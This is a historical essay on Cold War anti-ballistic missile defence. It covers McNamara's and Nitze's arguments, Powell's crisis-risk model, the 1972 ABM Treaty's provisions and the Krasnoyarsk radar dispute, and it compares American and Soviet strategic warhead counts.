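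Countries with small arsenals worried about the cost of an ABM race. American officials found that the British feared it "would price them out of the nuclear business", and Britain later paid for Chevaline, an expensive upgrade to get its warheads past the Moscow interceptors.

### Nitze's two tests

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative revived the problem in the 1980s, because Reagan wanted both a shield and deep cuts in missiles. In February 1985 Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam wrote in a private note, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that the Soviets were doing all they could to argue that these aims conflicted. They said they would have to build more intercontinental missiles if the shield went ahead. The Soviet claim was also a bargaining position, but Dam thought the difficulty was real and that the administration had not solved it.

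Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, offered an answer in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. He imagined a gradual move from nuclear missiles to non-nuclear defences, with large cuts along the way, and set two conditions that any defence would have to meet. *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a chapter in *America's Cold Warrior*, calls them the "Nitze Criteria".

The defence first had to be survivable, or able to withstand an attack on itself. Otherwise, Nitze said, the defences would be "tempting targets", Time magazine reported. A country that can blind a shield by destroying a few radars has a reason to fire at them early in a crisis. McNamara had considered this danger in planning a defence for the Minuteman silos. He estimated that about 280 missiles would survive an attack in 1974, but 90 fewer might survive if the Soviet Union attacked the radars before the silos.

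The defence also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to it had to cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome the addition. A shield passes this test if the cost ratio above is below 1. A shield might handle the existing threat at a reasonable price and still fail, because countering the next hundred warheads would cost more than adding them.

A shield that passed both tests would give a rival little reason to attack it and little hope of outbuilding it. The transition, when both sides have only partial shields, would still be dangerous. The tests also do not cover how a country might behave in a dispute once its shield made it feel safer.

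### Do governments really react to each other?

In McNamara's account, each government watches the other and builds accordingly. Some people who studied or took part in the arms race thought governments often built for reasons of their own.

Nitze believed there was no arms race in the 1960s and 1970s because only Moscow was racing, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, another chapter in the book about him. If he was right, the Soviet build-up would have happened with or without an American shield. The number of American missiles did level off in those years, which supports Nitze, but the United States was also putting more warheads on each one.

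In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, Halperin (2011) examined the bureaucratic and domestic politics behind Johnson's decision. He found McNamara's San Francisco speech the most puzzling event, since it announced an ABM system after McNamara had argued against one for so long. Johnson could have built no shield, a thin one against China, or a thick one against the Soviet Union. He chose the thin shield, which *Time* described as his usual middle course.

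The 1966 memorandum shows the pressure on McNamara. The Joint Chiefs wanted to begin, and Congress had just added about $168 million for Nike-X production, which the administration had not requested. The Army had proposed one deployment after another since 1958, and in 1959 it wanted 120 batteries of an earlier system, Nike-Zeus. McNamara noted that most of it would have needed replacing almost before it was ready. Engineers had moved on to better radars and faster interceptors, and each advance gave supporters a new reason to build.

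Yet the United States was also clearly reacting to the Soviet Union. It spent only $12.2 million developing Nike-Zeus in the three budget years before the Soviet satellite Sputnik went up in October 1957. It spent $66 million in the next year and $237 million in the year after that. Soviet actions seem to have made money and political support available, while the armed services, Congress and the engineers shaped what the country bought.

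McNamara's argument is weaker as a forecast because a government may build more missiles when its rival has no shield, or may not respond when its rival has one. But domestic politics can also make a race harder to stop, as McNamara feared when he imagined Tampa and Sacramento demanding interceptors. And even if the Soviet Union was going to build the extra missiles anyway, the American shield would still have had to defend against them.

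### Bigger risks behind a shield

Suppose a government will accept a 10 per cent chance of being hit by a nuclear missile to win a dispute. It then gets a shield that stops half of all missiles. If it still accepts a 10 per cent chance of being hit, it can let the risk of a launch rise to 20 per cent. If it does, the country is no safer, because its government has used the extra protection to take a harder line. The chance of a launch has doubled, and so has the chance that the opponent suffers the retaliation.

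Powell examined this effect shortly after President George W. Bush ordered a national missile defence in December 2002. Supporters said a shield would free the United States to act against hostile states with a few nuclear missiles. Powell asked what would happen if they were right.

He began with the old puzzle of how nuclear weapons could help either side get its way in an ordinary dispute when both can retaliate, since neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. Thomas Schelling's answer was that leaders do not fully control a crisis. An accident, a misread warning or a local commander's mistake could start a war that nobody chose, and the risk grows the longer a confrontation lasts. A government can therefore put pressure on its opponent by credibly threatening to stay in the confrontation a little longer.

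Powell defined a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run in order to prevail. It depends on three quantities: *w*, the value of winning the dispute; *s*, the cost of backing down; and *d*, the cost of a nuclear disaster. A state that runs a risk *r* and otherwise wins can expect *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. This is at least as good as backing down, which costs *s*, as long as *r* is no greater than:

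resolve = (*w* + *s*) ÷ (*w* + *d*)

If a state values winning at 10, backing down at 0 and a disaster at −90, its resolve is 10 ÷ 100, or 10 per cent. If it values winning at 30 instead, its resolve rises to 30 ÷ 120, or 25 per cent.

Powell compared such a crisis to an auction in which everyone, including the losers, has to pay the second-highest bid. Each side's bid is the risk of disaster it will accept before giving in. If one side would give in at 3 per cent and the other at 8 per cent, the crisis ends at 3 per cent. The tougher side wins, but both have run the 3 per cent risk.

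If everyone knows which side is tougher, there is no crisis, because the weaker side gives in at the start rather than run a risk and lose anyway. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the tougher. Even then, states stop well short of their limits, because running a little more risk improves their chances without guaranteeing that the other side will quit. In Powell's basic case, each side thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 per cent. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

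### When the chance of being hit goes up

Powell applied the model to a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state. The United States first decides whether to intervene, and the small state then decides whether to resist. The contest in risk begins only if the United States intervenes and the small state resists. He represented a "rogue" state as one that the United States believes is unusually willing to run risks. In his main example, the United States is 90 per cent confident that its opponent's resolve is at least 10 per cent.

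A shield does not prevent the small state from launching a missile, but it reduces the expected damage. If *e* is the share of attacks it stops, the cost of a disaster falls from *d* to (1 − *e*)*d*, and the United States acts as if its resolve were:

resolve with a shield = (*w* + *s*) ÷ (*w* + (1 − *e*)*d*)

With the earlier numbers and a shield that stops half of all attacks, this gives 10 ÷ 55, or about 18 per cent. That is lower than the 20 per cent in the simple case because the United States loses its victory in the dispute if a missile is launched, even if the shield stops it.

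The United States might be hit more often because the shield changes how the two sides behave in a crisis, an effect the formula alone does not capture. Behind this shield, a government at its limit accepts an 18 per cent risk of launch and a 9 per cent chance of being hit, slightly less than without the shield. But states rarely reach their limits. Without a shield, the small state is so clearly the more determined side that the United States usually stays out or gives in early, and the risk remains tiny. With one, the United States has a real chance of winning and is more willing to press on. Neither side can then be sure which is more determined, so a crisis is more likely to become dangerous.

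The limits in this illustrative table come from the formula above. The chances of a launch and a hit come from solving the simplest version of Powell's game, in which the two sides choose only when to quit. The calculation uses Powell's assumptions about a rogue opponent, who thinks American resolve without a shield is equally likely to be above or below 10 per cent.

| Share of attacks the shield stops | Highest launch risk acceptable to a government with 10% resolve | Chance that the crisis ends in a launch | Chance that the United States is hit |
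|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 18% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 36% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 53% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 69% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 92% | 35% | 0.3% |

The chance of being hit is the chance of a launch multiplied by the share of attacks that get through. A shield that stops 90 per cent of attacks makes the United States safer only if launches become less than ten times as likely. Here they become about twenty times as likely. In this version, the chance of being hit returns to its starting level only when the shield stops about 97 per cent of attacks.

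These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on what each side believes about the other and leave out the opening decisions to intervene and resist. But Powell's fuller game has the same pattern. He found that the chance of a strike on the United States rises as the shield improves, peaks at a very high level of effectiveness and then falls. The chance that an attack is launched at all drops below its original level only when the shield is virtually flawless. By then the United States is so clearly the tougher side that the opponent gives in. The more determined the opponent seems, the better the shield has to be before this happens.

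The American system was reportedly required to be 95 per cent effective against a small attack. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, thought that it might reach 80 to 90 per cent on the test range within a few years but would do much worse in actual use. In Powell's model, American leaders know exactly how good the shield is and still run more risk, because doing so makes sense for them. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter had warned of a separate danger, that leaders would overestimate their shield.

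### What the shield's owner gains

Powell accepted much of what supporters of missile defence claimed. A shield gives the United States more freedom to intervene, and it makes the small state more likely to back down without a fight. On average the United States is better off, because it values the disputes it wins more than it minds the added danger, so a government could understand the whole argument and still choose to build a shield.

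Powell expected these gains to be modest unless the shield was very good. With a moderately effective shield, the small state is still clearly the more determined side, so the United States is only slightly more likely to intervene. The gains are smallest when the survival of the small state's government is at stake. Its leaders will usually run greater risks to stay in power than the United States will to remove them, and Powell thought they could deter an American attempt to overthrow them unless the shield was almost perfect.

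The argument depends on a few assumptions. One is that even a single nuclear explosion would be worse for the United States than giving way in a regional dispute. This seems reasonable, since Fetter calculated that a 20-kiloton bomb, small by modern standards, could kill 40,000 people in a sparsely populated city without civil defences. Another is that a crisis can get out of control. Experts disagree about whether new nuclear states are more prone to accidents than the old ones, but the model assumes only that there is some risk leaders cannot remove.

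Powell also kept the shield's effectiveness fixed during a crisis, did not let either side change how fast the risk grew, and left out an arms race. A small state that doubled its missile force could make the same number of interceptors much less effective, which would bring back McNamara's problem on a smaller scale.

His results apply to a large power with a shield facing a small power without one. If two countries had a thousand warheads each, a shield that stopped half of them would still let 500 through, and the damage would be nearly as great as before. So the shield would do little to embolden its owner, unless the owner first destroyed most of the other side's weapons. Halving an attack makes far more difference when the enemy has only a handful of missiles, and McNamara in 1967 and Bush in 2002 justified their shields as defenses against that kind of enemy.

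## What did the 1972 treaty forbid, and why did both sides sign?

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences and restricted large radars, so that each side would have years of warning if the other began to build such a defence. Some American officials supported the treaty because they thought mutual vulnerability was safer. Others wanted to limit Soviet defences until Congress would pay for better American ones. Soviet leaders seem to have worried most about American technology.

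### What each side could build

The treaty covered unfinished missile defences as well as finished ones. Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) forbade each country to deploy a nationwide defence or to "provide a base" for one. Under Article II, a launcher or radar counted as part of an ABM system even if it was under construction or mothballed.

Each side could have two small sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site had to fit inside a circle with a radius of 150 kilometres and could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. According to the commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence.

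Two hundred interceptors could do little against a full attack. Historian James Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) records that a companion agreement, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed at the same summit, froze the Soviet Union at 1,618 land-based missile launchers and 740 on submarines. Even if each missile had carried only one warhead and every American interceptor had hit, the two sites would have stopped fewer than one warhead in ten.

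The 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. Either country could switch once to the other kind of site, but only with advance notice and only in a year when the treaty came up for its five-yearly review. The Grand Forks system has been inactive since 1976, according to NTI's *ABM Treaty*. For most of the treaty's life, the United States had no working shield against long-range missiles, although it was allowed a small one.

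Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. That left fixed launchers on land, which are easier to find and count. The article also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly. The limit of 100 interceptors applied only to those at launch sites, so with quick reloading, 100 launchers might have been able to fire several hundred. Satellites can count launchers but not spare interceptors stored in a warehouse.

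A country might also have turned its air defences into a missile shield, as some American analysts had suspected of the Soviet Tallinn system. Article VI therefore forbade both sides to give other missiles or radars the ability to stop strategic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode", a vague phrase. According to Greenburg (1995), in *Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, the Pentagon's director of research, John Foster, told the Senate in 1972 that a test would count if the target could fly faster than two kilometres per second or higher than 40 kilometres. But this was the Pentagon's own guideline, and the Senate heard that nobody had officially discussed it with the Soviets. The two governments later agreed on statements covering this and other unclear points, according to the Russian arms-control expert Pavel Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*.

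### Why the treaty limited radars

An interceptor needs a radar to find and track the warhead. The most important kind was the large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish and can follow many objects at once. The treaty allowed each side two of these and 18 smaller radars at a silo field. Around a capital, it confined all ABM radars to six areas, each no more than three kilometres across.

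Both countries also wanted radars to warn them of an attack. The treaty allowed any number of these, but new ones had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles, but it is poorly placed to track warheads as they fall on targets far inland, which a radar must do to guide interceptors.

These rules gave each side early warning of a breach. A country might stockpile interceptors in secret, but it could not hide a radar the size of a large building, and the interceptors were of little use without such radars. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) described large phased-array radars as "a key to providing a nation-wide defense" and noted that they take years to build. McNamara estimated that even the lighter version of Nike-X would take about seven years to complete. A rival that saw construction begin could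 have used those years to add warheads or decoys.

The time needed to build radars also made the withdrawal clause less dangerous. The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let a party leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", provided it gave six months' notice and explained what the events were. Six months is too short for the other side to design and build a new missile. But a country that obeyed the treaty until the day it left would still have had to build most of its radars, which would have given its rival much longer than six months to respond.

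Michael Krepon, an American arms-control expert, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that the treaty distinguished between kinds of radar to relieve "worst-case assumptions". If planners could see that the radars for a large shield did not exist, they could safely wait.

### Checking without inspectors

Under Article XII, each country checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, called "national technical means", rather than by sending inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. The promise not to hide things did not require either country to change its existing building practices, so a shed that already covered a construction site could stay.

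The limits therefore had to concern things that a satellite or distant radar could observe, such as the number of launchers or the direction an antenna faced. Foster's guideline for tests worked the same way. Sidney Graybeal, an American negotiator, explained that the United States would have grounds for a complaint if its sensors detected a Soviet SA-10, an air-defence missile, climbing above 40 kilometres.

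Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the two governments set up in December 1972. Its members could discuss suspicious activities, exchange information voluntarily, agree on how to dismantle forbidden equipment and consider amendments, but they could not issue rulings or impose penalties. At the first review, in 1977, both governments agreed that the treaty had worked well and needed no changes. The Federation of American Scientists commentary says that whenever the United States raised a question, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information showed that it was no cause for concern, but this does not fit the dispute that began in 1983.

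### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a large phased-array radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade it. The complex was 479 feet long and 288 feet wide. It stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across Soviet territory, according to a press report in the CIA's files, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Some American experts thought it could guide interceptors defending Soviet missile fields and saw it as a sign that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defense. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

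According to two former Soviet arms-control officials, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, whose account Krepon draws on, neither explanation was right. The Soviet Union needed early warning of missiles arriving from the north-east, but a legal site such as Noril'sk, in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure to support the work. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the inland site because it was cheaper, and used space tracking as the cover story.

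Former officials might prefer to describe their government as thrifty rather than aggressive, but a private Soviet note from the time, not written to persuade Americans, supports their account. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control in Moscow, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward. According to the National Security Archive, which published the note, he described the radar's purpose as covering the north-eastern direction of attack.

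American satellites had therefore detected a real breach, though the Reagan administration probably misjudged the reason for it. This mistake mattered less because the treaty's rule concerned where the radar stood and which way it faced, so nobody had to prove what Soviet leaders intended to do with it. Even strong American supporters of arms control, including McNamara, publicly rejected the Soviet explanation.

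Getting the radar removed took much longer than finding it. Soviet officials responded with their own accusations. An internal brief, National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, pointed to a new American phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland, outside American territory. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That October Moscow stopped construction and gave the site to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. At one stage Soviet negotiators argued that they had to destroy only the antenna's face and could keep the building, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

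The United States wanted the whole radar removed. In August 1988 it said it had been asking for this for more than five years and might declare the radar a "material breach", which in international law can entitle the other party to suspend its own obligations. It also refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic missiles while the radar stood. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the quarrel had become about "face", with Washington insisting on an admission that Moscow was determined not to give.

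Mikhail Gorbachev gave way in September 1989, writing to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called the radar a clear violation of the treaty. Americans first saw evidence of dismantling in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), nearly seven years after the accusation.

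The radar was still unfinished when work stopped in 1988, so the long argument had done the United States little military harm. The treaty had provided the time its designers intended. The pressure to remove the radar came from outside the treaty, because Gorbachev wanted an agreement to cut strategic missiles and could not get one while the radar stood. A Soviet leader with no interest in further agreements could have finished it. The United States would then have had to either tolerate the breach or loosen its own limits, and the Commission could not have helped.

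### Kosygin's objection

When the United States first proposed limits on missile defence, Soviet leaders did not think their own defences were a problem. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), Americans first made the case to them at the Glassboro summit, where McNamara lectured Kosygin on the subject. As McNamara later remembered it, Kosygin answered that defence was moral and offence was immoral.

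The American record of the meeting, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, shows that Kosygin also disliked McNamara's economic argument. McNamara had said in a recent speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin complained of a "commercial approach" and told President Johnson that he was still shocked. Johnson assured him that the United States wanted to discuss offensive weapons as well, and urged him to talk further with McNamara.

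Less than three years later, Soviet negotiators accepted tight limits on ABM systems almost as soon as the United States proposed them. They might have been persuaded by McNamara's view, which American scientists had been explaining to Soviet colleagues for years. But Moscow had also changed its position on what the talks should cover. In 1967, according to NTI, it would not limit defences unless the talks included offensive weapons. By the time the talks reached an impasse, Moscow wanted a treaty on ABM systems alone, and Washington insisted on including offensive missiles. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had been catching up in offensive missiles, and the United States had announced a more advanced ABM system. Each government was trying to limit the weapons in which the other was ahead or gaining, which it would have done whether or not it believed in mutual vulnerability.

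### From Sentinel to Safeguard

The light shield against China that McNamara announced in September 1967 became known as Sentinel. A draft memorandum from the previous December, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), lists the events that had forced a decision, including the new interceptors around Moscow, a faster Soviet missile build-up than intelligence had forecast, and China's test of a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles. Many people near the proposed sites objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs.

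Richard Nixon had promised voters in 1968 that he would restore American strategic superiority. In March 1969 his administration replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for a dozen sites. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted Safeguard mainly to defend the Minuteman silos, and also to stop accidental or small attacks, including any from China. This was closer to the defence McNamara had been willing to consider. But Safeguard was also meant to give American cities some protection, and many defence officials hoped it would lead to a larger system.

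According to the historian John Maurer (2018) in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American strength in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce an ABM system far better than any the Soviets could build. They saw no reason to bargain this advantage away.

Nixon also wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and Cameron argues that he hoped to trade limits on it for a halt to the Soviet missile build-up. Both purposes required Congress to pay for the system, and the war in Vietnam had turned many senators against new military programmes. Critics called Safeguard expensive and unworkable. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

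### Bargaining over the limits

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. Over the next two years, the Defense Department shifted its views on how strict an ABM treaty should be as its hopes of getting money from Congress changed. The table follows Maurer's account.

| Period | What the Defense Department expected from Congress | What it wanted from a treaty |
|---|---|---|
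| Mid-1969 | Funding for Safeguard, still in dispute | Room for all 12 American sites |
| Autumn 1969 to spring 1970 | No more than two sites in the near future | A strict limit that would hold the Soviets to the same number |
| 1971 | Eventually four sites, to defend missile fields | Four American sites for every Soviet one |

In April 1970 the United States proposed allowing each side only one or two ABM sites. The Soviet negotiators accepted the principle immediately. After that summer's Senate debate, it seemed that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended missile silos, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. American negotiators spent much of the following year asking for four American sites to one Soviet site, and then two to one, while the Soviets insisted on equal numbers.

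The Defense Department eventually lost interest in Safeguard and proposed a different system, with several short-range interceptors beside each silo. This would have required thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars. The department wanted a treaty that allowed all of them but limited Soviet defenses to Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would never accept unequal terms, and dropped the idea.

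The talks were also stuck on whether to limit offensive missiles. By late 1970 Nixon had no way out of Vietnam and no progress yet with China, and he needed a diplomatic success. In May 1971, after secret contacts, the two governments agreed to negotiate a treaty on ABM systems together with "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. They eventually signed a permanent treaty on defences and an agreement on missiles that would last only five years.

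Laird's side got several things it wanted in the treaty. State Department and arms-control officials had favoured a complete ban, partly because it would have been easier to check, since any test of ABM equipment would have been proof of cheating. The Defense Department was willing to accept a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep its test ranges, where the treaty allowed each side 15 launchers. The department also kept the right to research new kinds of defence. Under an agreed statement, if either side created a system based on "other physical principles", the two governments would discuss how to limit it.

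Officials at the Defense Department and on Nixon's National Security Council staff insisted on the withdrawal clause, which the Soviets and the American supporters of a permanent ban thought unnecessary. These officials regarded the treaty as a way to hold off Soviet defences until American technology improved and Congress was more willing to pay.

### Did the signatories believe in vulnerability?

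Gerard Smith, who led the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and William Rogers, the Secretary of State, argued that a shield on either side would upset the nuclear balance, and they wanted to stop ABM construction altogether. McNamara had held a similar view of heavy shields, but the president he served, Lyndon Johnson, had other reasons to seek a treaty. Johnson could not easily afford an ABM race while paying for both the Vietnam War and an ambitious social programme. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences while the Soviets built theirs, and a treaty would limit both.

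Kissinger was divided. In May 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". In public, Nixon adopted the language of arms control and told Congress that the agreements reduced "the causes of fear". A few weeks before signing them, he had complained privately that Americans no longer cared enough to defend their allies. Cameron concludes that Nixon shared many of his critics' doubts but thought this was the best deal he could get while Congress opposed new weapons. LSE's *The Double Game*, a summary of Cameron's book, reports his argument that Kennedy and Johnson also hid their real beliefs behind the language of strategy.

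Maurer puts more weight on the Defense Department's search for an advantage, and argues in a later book that a central purpose of the talks was to steer the nuclear competition towards areas of American strength. The changes in Laird's position are good evidence for this. If he had thought missile defenses were dangerous in themselves, the chance of getting more money for them would have given him no reason to loosen the limits. Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, an account from inside the administration, likewise says that the Defense Department took up SALT because Congress was cutting its budget.

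Both historians give Congress a large role, which makes it hard to separate principle from politics. Nixon and Laird may not have accepted the argument for vulnerability, but by the late 1960s many experts and much of the public did. Other senators opposed Safeguard because of its cost or because they doubted it would work. Without this opposition, the United States might have built a dozen sites. McNamara's argument probably influenced the treaty more by helping deny Nixon the money than by persuading him.

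Historians know much less about Soviet motives, because few of the relevant documents are available. Cameron says American ABM systems were the greatest Soviet concern in the talks. He also cites the historian Vladislav Zubok, who thinks Moscow wanted to turn its growing military power into diplomatic standing. An agreement between equals would have helped with that.

American critics of the treaty believe Soviet leaders never accepted vulnerability. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours missile defence, cites Detinov's statement that the treaty freed Soviet resources for a new generation of missiles with multiple warheads. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, Fisher (1989) argued that Soviet work on defences had barely slowed after 1972.

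This is reasonable evidence that Soviet leaders did not sign to end the arms race, but weaker evidence that they rejected McNamara's reasoning. The treaty permitted research and the Moscow site, and the Defense Department also kept all the research it could. And if Soviet planners moved money from interceptors to missiles because missiles were the better investment, they were acting on the same cost comparison that had shocked Kosygin in 1967. By 1989, at least, Soviet leaders were willing to give up something to keep the treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Shevardnadze said some people had complained about the decision to tear down Krasnoyarsk, and that he defended it by saying "we are saving the ABM treaty".

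### Brennan's objection

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, thought both governments were making a terrible mistake. He popularised the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, because he thought the policy was mad. He argued that a government's first duty is to protect its people and that leaving them exposed on purpose is immoral. In his view, promising not to try to stop Soviet missiles was worse than being unable to stop them.

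Brennan also thought the policy was bad strategy because deterrence might fail through an accident or miscalculation, and an undefended country would then have no way to limit the damage. He wanted to limit offensive weapons and allow defences. Maurer places him among a small group of American scholars who believed that arms control should reduce Soviet military advantages, a view that influenced officials in Washington more than it influenced other academics.

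His moral argument resembled the one Kosygin had made at Glassboro. Other Americans kept making it long after the treaty took effect. Kenneth Nichols, a retired general who had helped run the wartime atomic bomb project, did not believe that a shield would make Moscow expect a first strike. In an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Kenneth Nichols* (1986), he said that he "could never understand that line of thinking" and that people throughout history had found ways to make each new weapon less effective.

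The treaty's supporters replied to Brennan that it did not sacrifice Americans, because they would be exposed to Soviet attack whatever their government did. Safeguard could not have protected the population from a full Soviet attack, and Laird had proposed it only as a limited defence. By McNamara's estimates, even the heavier Nike-X system would have left tens of millions of Americans dead once the Soviet Union had responded to it.

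This reply is strong for 1972, but it does not fully answer the objection. McNamara's own figures implied that even a partial shield would save some lives, so he and his successors had to argue that the greater risk of war outweighed them. The reply also depends on the technology of the time, while the treaty had no end date and banned the development of whole classes of defence, including those in space. Brennan's case would become stronger if stopping missiles became cheaper than adding them. Laird and his allies had kept the research, the test ranges and the right to withdraw in case that happened.

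## Did the treaty restrain the arms race before 2002?

The treaty kept missile shields small, but both countries went on adding nuclear warheads for almost two decades after signing it. Critics conclude that the treaty failed or even encouraged the build-up. Defenders answer that the build-up had other causes and might have been larger if both countries had built shields.

### What the treaty was supposed to do

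The treaty put no limit on offensive missiles, but its supporters expected it to affect them. Its preamble called limits on missile defence "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviets in May 1972 that the United States might have grounds to withdraw if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years.

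McNamara's theory implied that arsenals would level off, because a government facing no missile defenses would stop adding missiles once it had enough to deter an attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Failure of the ABM Treaty*, an essay from the early months of George W. Bush's presidency, judged the treaty by this prediction.

The essay also argued that the ban on defences gave Soviet planners a reason to build more warheads. Around 1974, long-range missiles became accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. Because the silos had almost no defences, a country that built enough accurate warheads might hope to disarm its rival.

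Defenders of the treaty make a more modest prediction, that arsenals may grow for other reasons but will grow less than they would have with missile defenses. This is harder to test because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without the treaty.

### The warhead counts

*Clinton's ABM Treaty Muddle*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Spring and Holmes, 1995), argues that the treaty was a "colossal" failure if it was meant to limit offensive arms. By the paper's count, Soviet strategic warheads, those able to reach the United States, rose from just over 2,000 in 1972 to over 12,000 by 1990.

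Norris and Cochran (1997) compiled a more detailed count, *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The table uses their Soviet figures up to 1990 and American figures that count deployed warheads in much the same way. The American figure for 1990 comes from the Naval Submarine League. The last row comes from data Russia declared under a later treaty, as reported by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Russian research centre, and from a private compilation, Johnston's Archive's *Strategic Nuclear Forces of the World, March 2008* (2008).

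| Year | Soviet or Russian strategic warheads | American strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1,466 | 5,330 |
| 1972 | 2,550 | 7,873 |
| 1975 | 3,565 | 10,090 |
| 1980 | 7,488 | 10,608 |
| 1985 | 9,997 | 11,974 |
| 1990 | 11,252 | 12,304 |
| 2002 (Russia), 2000 (United States) | 5,518 | 6,380 |

The Heritage figures exaggerate the Soviet growth, but the treaty's record is still poor after correcting for this. The Heritage figures imply a sixfold increase, while Norris and Cochran's show an increase of about 4.4 times, with a peak of 11,540 in 1989. The Soviet Union declared 10,271 warheads in September 1990.

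The American arsenal grew by 56 per cent between 1972 and 1990, and half of that increase came in the first three years. The arsenal then stayed nearly level until about 1983, which looks a little like the predicted plateau, although the Soviet arsenal was growing quickly in those years. American growth resumed in the mid-1980s. The Naval Submarine League attributes this to the MX, a new land-based missile with ten warheads, but the United States deployed only 50 of them. The 1,600 cruise missiles it put on bombers added far more. A ballistic missile shield could not have stopped these cruise missiles, so their deployment is weak evidence about the effects of banning such a shield.

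No count is exact. Norris and Cochran assumed that each Soviet missile carried as many warheads as it could hold or as treaties allowed, but thought it unlikely that every missile did. The Pentagon's public estimates were lower. For the start of 1981, it estimated 7,000 Soviet warheads and 9,000 American ones. The American figure was lower partly because the Pentagon counted fewer bombs for aircraft. But the Soviet total rises steeply in both sets of estimates.

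The American strategic stockpile, including stored warheads, shrank slightly under the treaty, even as the number of warheads ready for use grew. The entries for missiles and bombers in NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* add up to 14,680 strategic warheads in 1972 and 13,395 in 1990. The table's printed total for 1972 is lower, apparently by mistake.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay also claimed that the years after 1972 saw the largest and fastest expansion in history "by nearly every measure". Together, the two countries added about 13,400 deployed strategic warheads in the sixteen years after the treaty, compared with about 8,200 in the sixteen years before it. But their combined total more than quadrupled in the earlier period and only a little more than doubled in the later one.

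### Why the arsenals grew

Most of the growth came from putting more warheads on each missile. Between 1972 and 1984 the Soviet Union reduced its land-based missile launchers from 1,547 to 1,398, while the number of warheads on them rose to 6,420. Two types of missile carried most of these warheads. At full strength the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, with up to ten warheads each, and 360 SS-19s, with up to six. Together they could carry 5,240 warheads, twice the Soviet strategic arsenal of 1972.

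The 1972 freeze on missile launchers did not limit MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target), and a second agreement in 1979 limited them only moderately, according to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2019) concludes that early arms control agreements did little to reduce Soviet forces because Moscow was putting several warheads on each missile.

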